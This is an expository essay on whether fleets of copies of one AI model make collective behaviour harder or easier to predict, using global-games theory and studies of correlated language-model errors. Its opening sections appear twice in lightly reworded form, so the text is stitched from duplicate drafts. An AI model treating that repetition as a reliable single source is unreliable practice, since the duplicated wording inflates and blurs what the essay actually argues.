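# Whether using the same AI model everywhere makes collective AI behavior more or less predictable

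## Coordination games, private signals and copies of a model

AI agents now make decisions on behalf of many people, and a group of these agents may consist entirely of copies. Copies are agents that run the same model weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that turn an input into an output), even if they receive different inputs. One line of research, from economics, suggests that this sameness makes the group's behavior harder to predict, while another, mostly from computer science, suggests that it makes prediction easier.

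In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a mutual fund whose investors each let an AI agent decide whether to withdraw now or stay until the fund's investments mature. The fund has 50 shares worth 1 each, 30 of them held by investors who may leave early. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because a hurried sale fetches a poor price, and the investors who stay bear the loss. The remaining assets then earn a return that depends on the state of the economy. If the return is 20 per cent, an investor who stays ends up with 1.20 if nobody else leaves, but with only about 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Leaving pays 1 in either case, so each agent does best to stay if the others stay and to leave if the others leave.

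Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI systems' common training data, similar architectures and shared market data make several self-fulfilling outcomes, including coordinated runs, more likely. If the fund's condition could lead to either a run or calm, even someone who knows that condition exactly cannot tell which will happen, so the agents' collective behavior becomes harder to forecast.

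The opposing claim starts from *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), which observes that source code determines what an AI agent does, so one can in certain cases predict the agent reliably, for instance by running a copy of it in a simulated environment. If thirty agents are copies of one model, anyone who has the model can test it beforehand on the inputs the agents will receive, which makes their collective behavior easier to forecast.

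Danielsson and Uthemann draw on both ideas. They also want financial authorities to build AI systems that would query private firms' AI systems about how they would respond to an intervention.

### The investment game

A simpler game has the same tension as the fund and much easier algebra. It comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993), where it has two players. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey of the field, sets out the version with a large population.

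Each agent either invests or does not. Not investing pays 0. Investing pays

θ + l − 1,

where l is the share of the other agents who invest. The quantity θ is the fundamental, the fact about the world that decides how well each action pays. In the investment game it is the quality of the project; in the fund it is the strength of the economy behind the fund's assets. Investing corresponds to staying in the fund, and not investing to withdrawing. Because investing pays more for each agent the more others do it, this is a coordination game.

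Suppose first that everyone knows θ exactly, and knows that everyone else does. If all the others invest, l is 1 and the payoff from investing is θ. If none of them do, the payoff is θ − 1. When θ is below 0, both payoffs are negative, so staying out is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the others do. When θ is above 1, both are positive, so investing is dominant. Between 0 and 1, the best action depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, for example, the payoff from investing is 0.6 if all the others invest and −0.4 if none do.

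An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. For θ between 0 and 1 there are two equilibria, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does, leaving aside those in which agents choose at random. Multiplicity means that the same game, with the same information, has more than one equilibrium. In the fund, with the numbers given above, it occurs at every return from zero to about 53 per cent.

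The agents may not settle on the better equilibrium, even though each of them earns θ when all invest and nothing when all stay out. An agent who expects the others to stay out does best to stay out too, and if they all expect this, they will all be right. Morris and Shin point out that both sets of beliefs are coherent and fit the facts, so the theory cannot predict which will prevail unless it also explains where the beliefs come from. They trace the difficulty to two assumptions that theorists had made for convenience: that the fundamental is common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each agent is certain of what the others will do.

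### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose two agents measure θ with separate instruments, and both know that each instrument can be off by at most 0.1 in either direction. If the first agent reads 0.25, it knows that θ is at least 0.15, and so that investing pays if both invest. But the second agent's reading could be as low as 0.05, and an agent with that reading could not rule out that θ is −0.05. So the first agent knows that θ is positive but doesn't know whether the second agent knows it.

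With a higher reading of 0.45, the first agent knows that the second knows that θ is positive, but does not know that the second knows that the first knows. Each further layer of knowledge requires a reading 0.2 higher, so no reading is high enough for all of them.

An announcement that both agents hear, and that each knows the other has heard, supplies all the layers at once. A noisy reading of the fundamental with this property, one that all agents see and know that all see, is a public signal. A private signal is a noisy reading that only one agent sees. Morris and Shin use the distinction to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. The statement may add little to what traders know about the economy, but it tells each of them a good deal about what the others now believe, and in a coordination game that matters for its own sake. (If public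 signals are precise enough compared with private ones, they can bring multiplicity back.)

### Private signals and the cutoff of 1/2

Now take the common knowledge away. Each agent i sees only a private signal,

xᵢ = θ + εᵢ,

where the error εᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently for each agent. A coordination game of this kind, in which each agent sees the fundamental through a slightly different noisy signal, is a global game. Assume also that before the signals arrive all values of θ are equally likely. An agent with signal x then has x as its best estimate of θ. It also has x as its best estimate of any other agent's signal, though with a wider spread, √2σ, because two errors now separate the two readings.

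At some signals, the agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. If x is below 0, investing loses on average even if everybody else invests. If x is above 1, investing gains on average even if nobody else does. So we can first rule out every strategy that invests on a signal below 0 or stays out on a signal above 1.

Every agent can rule out the same choices, so the most hopeful view an agent can still take of the others is that they invest on every signal above 0. If an agent's own signal is just above 0, each of the others has a roughly even chance of having a signal below 0 and staying out. Investing then pays about 0 − 1/2, a clear loss, so the agent stays out too. This extends the range of signals on which agents stay out to include some just above 0.

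How far does it grow? Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the others invest only on signals above some cutoff k (the signal at which an agent switches from one action to the other), then an agent with signal x expects investing to pay

x − Φ((k − x) / √2σ).

The second term is the share of the others that the agent expects to stay out. Setting k = 0 and solving for the x that makes the whole expression zero gives the new border, which is about 0.15 when σ = 0.1. The same argument works from the top. The most pessimistic view not yet ruled out is that the others invest only on signals above 1, and even an agent with that view should invest on any signal above 0.85.

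Another round, starting from those borders, moves them to about 0.25 and 0.75. Further rounds move them to 0.31 and 0.69, then 0.36 and 0.64, then 0.40 and 0.60. The borders keep moving toward each other, and each can stop only at a signal k where an agent who receives k, and who expects the others to switch at k, is indifferent between investing and staying out.

Only one cutoff signal is possible. An agent at the cutoff has no reason to think its signal is higher or lower than the others', since any other agent's error is as likely to be above its own as below. It therefore expects half of the others to have higher signals and invest. With an expected l of 1/2, investing pays k − 1/2 on average, which is zero only when k = 1/2. The only strategy that survives is therefore to invest on a signal above 1/2 and stay out on a signal below it.

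Morris and Shin show the stronger result that the agent at the cutoff regards every value of l between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The proof uses the share of agents with signals above k, which is 1 − Φ((k − θ)/σ) when the fundamental is θ. This share is below a given number z exactly when θ is below k − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z). For an agent who has seen k, θ is normally distributed with mean k and standard deviation σ, so the probability of that event is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − z)), which equals z.

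This result lets an agent find its equilibrium action without working through any rounds of elimination. The agent estimates θ from its signal, treats all values of l as equally likely, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. It invests if its estimate is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below. The same method finds the cutoff in the fund, where an agent at the cutoff treats every number of other withdrawals from 0 to 29 as equally likely. With the numbers above, it switches at an expected return of about 14 per cent.

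The switch stays at 1/2 for any positive level of noise σ. The noise does affect how cleanly the population divides, since the share who invest at a given θ is 1 − Φ((1/2 − θ)/σ). With σ = 0.1, about 84 per cent invest when θ is 0.6 and about 16 per cent when it is 0.4. With σ = 0.02, practically everyone invests in the first case and practically nobody in the second. Private noise, however small, leaves only one equilibrium. The two equilibria return only when σ is exactly zero and the fundamental is common knowledge again.

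Carlsson and van Damme proved the general version for games with two players and two actions. As the noise vanishes, repeated elimination leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. The players may prefer the other equilibrium. When θ is 0.3 and the noise is small, almost everyone stays out and earns nothing, although each would earn 0.3 if all invested.

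The exact cutoff of 1/2 depends on all values of θ being equally likely beforehand, but Morris and Shin prove that under other starting beliefs the cutoff still approaches 1/2 as the noise shrinks. They also assume that, given θ, the agents' errors are independent of one another. This is a reasonable starting assumption for human investors who each do their own research, but much less obviously so for copies of a model.

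### What copies share

Copies of a model share the same weights, including whatever those weights took from the training data. They often share inputs as well. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, supply standardised data to many financial institutions. But inputs can also differ a great deal between copies. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the instructions of the business that deploys the model, the messages of its users, and the documents, search results and tool outputs it encounters. It also envisages two instances of Claude negotiating for different people. Separate instances have separate contexts and no shared memory, as *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out, and many of them work on a small subtask without knowing its purpose. Even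 two copies with identical inputs can give different answers, because a language model ordinarily picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random these picks are, and near zero there is very little randomness.

Homogeneity, the degree to which agents share weights, training data or inputs and so tend to judge and act alike, therefore needs to be measured. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave models from four families questions with one right and one wrong answer, and recorded which questions each run got wrong. The errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models of different families. A correlation of 1 would mean that the runs always failed on the same questions, and 0 that their failures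 were unrelated. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation for one Llama model from 0.85 to 0.54, with accuracy almost unchanged.

These were small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may well raise the correlations. I would not assume the exact figures hold for today's leading models.

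## Coordination games, private signals and copies of a model

AI agents now make decisions on behalf of many people, and a group of these agents may consist entirely of copies. Copies run the same model weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that turn an input into an output), even if they receive different inputs. Research in economics suggests that this sameness makes the group's behavior harder to predict, while research in computer science suggests that it makes prediction easier.

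*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a mutual fund in which each investor has an AI agent decide whether to withdraw now or stay until the fund's investments mature. The fund has 50 shares worth 1 each, and investors who may leave early hold 30 of them. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because a hurried sale fetches a poor price, and the investors who stay bear the loss. The remaining assets then earn a return that depends on the state of the economy. If the return is 20 per cent, an investor who stays ends up with 1.20 if nobody else leaves, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Leaving pays 1 in either case, so each agent does best to stay if the others stay and to leave if the others leave.

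Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI systems use common training data, similar architectures and the same market data, and that this makes several self-fulfilling outcomes more likely, including coordinated runs. If the fund's condition could lead to either a run or calm, even someone who knows that condition exactly cannot tell which will happen, so the agents' collective behavior is harder to forecast.

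The opposing claim starts from the observation in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) that source code determines what an AI agent does, so one can in certain cases predict the agent reliably, for instance by running a copy of it in a simulated environment. If thirty agents are copies of one model, anyone who has the model can test it beforehand on the inputs the agents will receive, which makes their collective behavior easier to forecast.

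Both ideas can appear in the same authors' work. Danielsson and Uthemann also want financial authorities to build AI systems that would query private firms' AI systems about how they would respond to an intervention.

### The investment game

A simpler game has the same tension as the fund and much easier algebra. It comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993), which studied it with two players. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey of the field, set out the version with a large population.

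Each agent either invests or does not. Not investing pays 0. Investing pays

θ + l − 1,

where l is the share of the other agents who invest. The quantity θ is the fundamental, the fact about the world that decides how well each action pays. In the investment game it is the quality of the project; in the fund it is the strength of the economy behind the fund's assets. Investing corresponds to staying in the fund, and not investing to withdrawing. Because investing pays more for each agent the more others do it, this is a coordination game.

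Suppose first that everyone knows θ exactly, and knows that everyone else does. Investing pays θ if all the others invest (l = 1) and θ − 1 if none of them do. When θ is below 0, both payoffs are negative, so staying out is best whatever the others do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. When θ is above 1, both payoffs are positive, so investing is dominant. When θ is between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, for example, investing pays 0.6 if all the others invest and −0.4 if none do.

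An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. When θ is between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria, leaving aside those in which agents choose at random. Everyone invests in one, and nobody invests in the other. Multiplicity is the existence of more than one equilibrium in the same game with the same information. With the numbers given above, the fund has multiplicity for every return from zero to about 53 per cent.

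The agents may not settle on the better equilibrium, even though each earns θ when all invest and nothing when all stay out. An agent who expects the others to stay out does best to stay out too, and if they all expect this, they will all be right. Morris and Shin point out that expecting everyone to invest and expecting everyone to stay out are both coherent beliefs that fit the facts, and that the theory can't predict which will prevail unless it also explains where the beliefs come from. They trace this problem to two assumptions that theorists made for convenience: that the fundamental is common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each agent is certain of what the others will do.

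### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a very demanding condition. Suppose that two agents read θ from separate instruments, and both know that each instrument may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the first agent reads 0.25, it knows that θ is at least 0.15, and so that investing pays if both invest. But the second agent's reading may be as low as 0.05, in which case the second agent cannot rule out that θ is −0.05. So the first agent knows that θ is positive but does not know whether the second agent knows it.

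With a higher reading of 0.45, the first agent knows that the second knows that θ is positive, but does not know that the second knows that the first knows it. Each further layer of knowledge requires a reading 0.2 higher, so no reading is high enough for all of them.

An announcement that θ is positive, which both agents hear and know the other has heard, supplies all the layers at once. A noisy reading of the fundamental that all agents see, and know that all see, is a public signal. A private signal is a noisy reading that only one agent sees. Morris and Shin use the distinction to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. The statement may add little to what traders know about the economy, but it tells each of them a good deal about what the others now believe, and in a coordination game that matters for its own sake. (If public signals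 are precise enough compared with private ones, they can bring multiplicity back.)

### Private signals and the cutoff of 1/2

Now take the common knowledge away. Each agent i sees only a private signal,

xᵢ = θ + εᵢ,

where the error εᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently for each agent. A coordination game of this kind, in which each agent sees the fundamental through a slightly different noisy signal, is a global game. Assume also that before the signals arrive all values of θ are equally likely. An agent with signal x then has x as its best estimate of θ. It also has x as its best estimate of any other agent's signal, though with a wider spread, √2σ, because two errors now separate the two readings.

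For some signals, such an agent need not think about the others. If its signal x is below 0, investing loses on average even if everybody else invests, and if x is above 1, investing gains on average even if nobody else does. That rules out every strategy that invests on a signal below 0 or stays out on one above 1.

Every agent can work out that the others will stay out on signals below 0. An agent whose signal is just above 0 can therefore at best expect the others to invest on every signal above 0. Even then, each of the others has a roughly even chance of holding a signal below 0 and staying out, so the expected payoff from investing is about 0 − 1/2. This is a clear loss, so agents also stay out on signals just above 0.

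How far does it grow? Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the others invest only on signals above some cutoff k (the signal at which an agent switches from one action to the other), then an agent with signal x expects investing to pay

x − Φ((k − x) / √2σ).

The second term is the share of the others that the agent expects to stay out. Setting k = 0 and solving for the x that makes the whole expression zero gives the new border, which is about 0.15 when σ = 0.1. The same argument works from the top. The most pessimistic remaining view is that the others invest only on signals above 1, and an agent who holds it should still invest on any signal above 0.85.

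Starting another round from those borders moves them to about 0.25 and 0.75. Further rounds move them to 0.31 and 0.69, then 0.36 and 0.64, then 0.40 and 0.60. The borders keep moving closer together, and each can stop only at a signal k where an agent who holds exactly k, and thinks the others switch at k, is indifferent between investing and staying out.

There is only one such signal. For an agent at the cutoff, any other agent's signal is as likely to be above its own as below, so it expects half of the others to hold higher signals and invest. With an expected l of 1/2, the average payoff from investing is k − 1/2, which is zero only when k = 1/2. The only strategy that survives is therefore to invest on a signal above 1/2 and stay out on a signal below it.

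Morris and Shin show the stronger result that the agent at the cutoff regards every value of l between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The proof starts from the share of agents with signals above k, which is 1 − Φ((k − θ)/σ) when the fundamental is θ. This share is below z exactly when θ is below k − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z). For an agent who has seen k, θ follows a normal distribution with mean k and standard deviation σ, so the probability that the share is below z is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − z)) = z.

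An agent can therefore take a shortcut. It can estimate θ from its signal, treat all values of l as equally likely, and choose the action with the higher expected payoff. It will invest if its estimate is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below, as in the equilibrium, without working through any rounds of elimination. The same shortcut finds the cutoff in the fund, where an agent at the cutoff treats every number of other withdrawals from 0 to 29 as equally likely. With the numbers above, the agent switches at an expected return of about 14 per cent.

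The switch stays at 1/2 for any positive noise σ, however small. The noise does affect how cleanly the population divides, since the share who invest at a given θ is 1 − Φ((1/2 − θ)/σ). With σ = 0.1, about 84 per cent invest when θ is 0.6 and about 16 per cent when it is 0.4. With σ = 0.02, practically everyone invests at 0.6 and practically nobody at 0.4. The two equilibria return only when σ is exactly zero and the fundamental is common knowledge again.

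Carlsson and van Damme proved the general version for two-player, two-action games. As the noise vanishes, repeated elimination leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium in which each player takes the action that is best if the other is equally likely to take either action. The players may prefer the other equilibrium. When θ is 0.3 and the noise is small, almost everyone stays out and earns nothing, although each would earn 0.3 if all invested.

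The exact figure of 1/2 depends on all values of θ being equally likely beforehand. This assumption matters fairly little, because Morris and Shin prove that under other starting beliefs the cutoff still approaches 1/2 as the noise shrinks. The derivation also assumes that, given θ, the agents' errors are independent of one another. That is a reasonable starting assumption for human investors who each do their own research, but much less obviously so for copies of a model.

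### What copies share

Copies of a model share the same weights, and so whatever those weights took from the training data. They often share inputs as well. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, supply standardised data to many financial institutions. But the inputs can also differ a great deal between copies. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the instructions of the business that deploys the model, the messages of its users, and the documents, search results and tool outputs it encounters. It also considers a case in which two instances of Claude negotiate for different people. Separate instances have separate contexts and no shared memory, as *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out, and many of them work on a small subtask without knowing where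 it fits. Even copies with identical inputs can give different answers, because a language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are, and near zero there is very little randomness.

Homogeneity, the degree to which agents share weights, training data or inputs and so tend to judge and act alike, is therefore something to measure. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave models from four families questions with one right and one wrong answer, and recorded which questions each run got wrong. The errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models of different families. A correlation of 1 would mean that the runs always failed on the same questions, and 0 that their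 failures were unrelated. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation for one Llama model from 0.85 to 0.54, with accuracy almost unchanged. A late stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer raised the correlation between runs of another model from 0.56 to 0.80.

Most of these were small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the questions came from a test about popular misconceptions, which may well raise the correlations. The exact figures may not hold for today's leading models. Still, similarity between separately trained models does not seem to be limited to weak ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes across three datasets.

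It is harder to say how much similarity is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Models that all get the easy questions right will agree on those questions even if they have nothing else in common.

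## What "predictable" means, and to whom

An economist who calls a group of agents predictable often means that the game the agents play has only one equilibrium. A risk manager more likely means that the group does much the same thing whenever conditions are the same. Someone with a copy of the agents' model may mean only that a test run correctly predicts what the group will do. A group can be predictable in any one of these senses but not in the others.

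When θ = 0.6 and everyone knows it exactly, the investment game has two equilibria, one where all agents invest and one where all stay out. If the agents have always invested and each expects the others to continue, they will all keep investing, and anyone who has watched them for a while can predict this. A newcomer who knows only the payoffs and θ can't, because the same payoffs are equally consistent with everyone habitually staying out.

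Now suppose the agents all watch the same coin toss and invest only on heads. This is an equilibrium too, because each agent does best to follow the coin if the others do. Economists call such a toss a sunspot, an event that matters only because everybody reacts to it. The outcome swings between everyone investing and no one investing, but an observer who sees the toss can predict it perfectly.

Outcomes can also swing when there is only one equilibrium. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, distinguish two reasons a crisis may break out without a matching change in the fundamental. The game may have several equilibria, with sunspots determining which one occurs, or only one, with the outcome depending on noise in information that all the traders see. They show that less noise can make the outcome more sensitive to this shared noise, even while the equilibrium stays unique.

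The outcome is l, the share of agents who invest. It is steady if l has a small variance across occasions with the same θ. An observer forecasts it well if the forecast's average squared error is small. The best forecast by this measure is the mean of l given everything the observer knows, and its average squared error is the variance of l that remains given that knowledge. On average, more knowledge can lower this variance but cannot raise it. Steadiness therefore depends only on the group and its circumstances, while the quality of a forecast also depends on who makes it.

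### Five observers

Five kinds of observer matter for the argument about copies:

- The outside analyst knows the payoffs, the value of θ and how large the agents' errors usually are, but nothing else about the agents.
- The record-keeper knows all this and also how the agents behaved on earlier occasions.
- The tester can put questions to the model, for example as a paying customer, but does not have the exact inputs that the agents will receive.
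- The insider has both the weights and the inputs, and so can run a copy on exactly what an agent will see.
- The participant is one of the agents. It knows the payoffs and its own signal, but not θ.

The financial authorities that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, which would query private firms' AI systems, are testers. A company that hosts its customers' agents on its own servers may be an insider. Hardly anyone is strictly an outside analyst, because hardly anyone knows the fundamental θ exactly. The category is still useful because, if even an outside analyst cannot forecast the outcome, something other than ignorance of θ makes it unpredictable.

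### The same crowd with individual and with shared errors

Take a crowd of 1,000 agents and set θ at 0.55, slightly above the cutoff of 1/2. Split each agent's error into two parts, so that agent i sees

xᵢ = θ + s + εᵢ.

All agents have the same shared error s, which may come from the model's training or from a report they all read. Each agent also has an individual error εᵢ, which may come from documents that only it sees or from randomness in how a language model picks its words. Both errors are normally distributed with mean 0, and the total error always has a standard deviation of 0.1.

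In the first case, errors are purely individual. An agent invests if its signal is above 0.5, which requires an error above −0.05, half a standard deviation below the mean. The probability of this is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Morris and Shin point out that in an infinitely large population, θ then exactly determines the share who invest. With 1,000 agents, the share varies slightly by chance, but stays between 66 and 72 per cent about 19 times out of 20.

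If nearly all of the error is now shared, with an individual part of only 0.01 and a shared part of just under 0.1, any single agent behaves as before. It invests with probability 0.69, and watching it alone, for however long, would not show which of the two crowds it belonged to. But the agents now all read almost the same number. Most of them invest if s is above −0.05, which has probability 0.69, and most stay out otherwise. In about 63 per cent of cases more than 95 per cent of the agents invest, in about 25 per cent fewer than 5 per cent do, and in the remaining 12 per cent the crowd divides more evenly. The outside analyst's best forecast is still that 69 per cent will invest, although a result close to that figure is now rare.

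### One equilibrium in both cases

The game has only one equilibrium in both cases, as long as all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, so these swings do not come from multiple equilibria. An agent with signal x still has x as its best estimate of θ. It can estimate another agent's signal without knowing θ or s, because both signals contain the same θ and the same s and differ only by the two individual errors. The difference between the signals has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014, compared with 0.14 without a shared error. Repeated elimination therefore works as before, but more slowly. The first round moves the lower border to about 0.03 instead of 0.15, and the two borders still meet at 1/2.

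*Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019) studies a closely related game using an agent's rank belief, the probability it assigns to another agent having a lower signal than its own. A signal can be a cutoff only if it equals the rank belief of an agent who sees it. When all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, the rank belief is 1/2 whatever signal the agent sees, so 1/2 is the only possible cutoff.

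If the agents start with a more definite belief about θ, an agent that sees an unusually high signal will suspect that the signal is partly due to its individual error, and its rank belief will rise above 1/2. Several cutoffs may then meet the condition. Multiplicity also returns if the individual errors disappear entirely, because the signal is then public.

In the example, the outside analyst can work out exactly what every agent will do with any given signal, but can't tell what the crowd will do because the signals depend on s.

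### Who can forecast the crowd

An observer who learns s can easily predict what the agents will do. If s is −0.08, the signals cluster around 0.47, which is three individual standard deviations below the cutoff, and about one agent in a thousand invests. If s is 0.02, they cluster around 0.57 and practically every agent invests. Knowing the sum θ + s is enough, even without knowing θ. So someone who doesn't know whether a bank is sound, but has read the mistaken report that all the agents rely on, may forecast a run better than someone who has inspected the bank's books.

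How much the record-keeper can learn depends on how long the shared error, s, lasts. If the model always reads projects of this kind 0.08 too low, the record-keeper can detect the error from a few past occasions and correct for it. If s is new each time, for example because it comes from that day's news, the record-keeper can learn only that the crowd invests about 69 per cent of the time.

An outside analyst who sees one agent invest should put the probability that the next one will too at 97 per cent in the crowd with the shared error, but leave it at 69 per cent when the errors are individual. The shared error that makes the crowd swing also makes each agent's behavior a good predictor of the others', which is why access to a copy can be so valuable.

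For a participant, a shared error makes the others easier to forecast. Suppose that an agent's own signal is 0.55. If errors are individual, it expects 64 per cent of the others to invest, but there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside the range from 22 to 96 per cent. If the error is nearly all shared, the others have almost the same signal as it does, and it can be practically certain that they will invest. (Only an agent very close to the cutoff is in real doubt about the others.)

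The table shows the typical size of each observer's forecast error, in percentage points, for the crowd of 1,000.

| Observer | Errors all individual | Error nearly all shared |
|---|---|---|
| Outside analyst | 1.5 | 44 |
| Someone who also knows s | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Participant with a signal of 0.55 | 27 | under 1 |

### How far the share swings

The outside analyst's figures come from a general formula. Let p be the probability that an agent invests, and ρ the correlation between the actions of any two agents. Count investing as 1 and staying out as 0. Each action then has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of actions has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The share who invest is the average of n actions, so its variance is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

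Var(l) = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the part with n in it shrinks as the crowd grows. With p = 0.69 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points at ρ = 0 and about 46 points at ρ = 1. Even a ρ of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one pair of agents, raises it to nearly 5 points, and a ρ of 0.1 raises it to about 15. The crowd with the shared error has a ρ of 0.91, which is lower than the 0.99 correlation between its agents' signals because two agents with nearly the same signal may still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

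Equivalently, the average of these n agents varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at ρ = 0.1, the average of a million agents varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones.

The values in the formula depend on what the observer knows. The correlation ρ is 0.91 for someone who knows θ but not s. Once the observer also knows s, the agents' remaining errors are independent, so ρ is zero, and p is usually close to 0 or 1.

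The formula also gives only the spread of the outcome, not the shape of its distribution. A ρ of 0.1 could mean that the share who invest alternates between roughly 55 and 84 per cent, so the agents never all make the same choice. But ρ is also 0.1 if the agents choose independently nine times out of ten and all make the same choice the tenth time, in which case nobody invests on about 3 per cent of occasions. The standard deviation is about 15 percentage points in both cases, but a bank would much prefer the first.

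In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found this kind of gap in practice. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed together on 5.2 per cent of 330 mathematics questions, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because all the models failed together on only 17 questions. Still, the result suggests that pairwise correlations may understate how often all models fail at once.

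### Evidence that models err together

Researchers worried about shared algorithms before language models were widely used. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that can rank job applicants either by their own judgment or with a common algorithm. They proved that both firms can sensibly choose the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet end up with worse hires on average than if each had used its own judgment. The paper is about the quality of decisions rather than their predictability, but the harm arises because firms that use the same algorithm repeat its mistakes.

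*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but one pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed.

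Picking at random is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This objection applies less to a study of much newer models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers for 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. To check whether the models were just failing on the hard pairs, Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard small open models had found each pair. The average correlation among the leading models hardly changed.

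The leading models seem to have their own blind spots, since their errors had almost no correlation (0.07) with those of the small models. This fits with *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow.

A correlation between models' forecasting errors can overstate how much they share the same misjudgments. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different companies for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. When an event with a true probability of 0.7 fails to happen, every good forecaster is too high by about 0.7. The correlation therefore reflects both shared misjudgment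 and luck. Luck less easily explains why all three models overestimated the probability of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

#### Copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, come closest to measuring s and εᵢ directly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Each estimate resembles a signal in the investment game. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the remainder.

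For the typical model, the shared part made up about 91 per cent of the variance in errors across questions. Thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging their answers reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent. Without a common bias on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent. If the shared part made up the same proportion of the variance in agents' errors in the investment game, the share of 1,000 agents who invest at θ = 0.55 would have a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points. This figure is only illustrative, because the models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and the questions were unusually hard for them.

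In the same data, the correlation between two copies' errors depends heavily on what the observer knows. Across questions, it was 0.91. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for the question and the particular run, it was between −0.01 and 0.03, as expected from independent errors. An observer who has seen a few copies answer a question can therefore roughly predict how the rest will answer it.

Records of other questions help much less. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to fit a simple correction for each model. The correction removed the model's overall bias but didn't change the errors specific to each question. A record-keeper could learn from such data that a model tends to guess too high and still have little idea how it will err on the next question.

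Shared inputs also caused copies to make similar errors. Some runs used a different version of the prompt. If each answer is compared only with the model's average on the question, regardless of prompt version, the errors of copies in the same run have a correlation of up to 0.65. Someone who knows a model's usual error on a question may therefore still miss a sizable shared error if they don't know which prompt the copies received.

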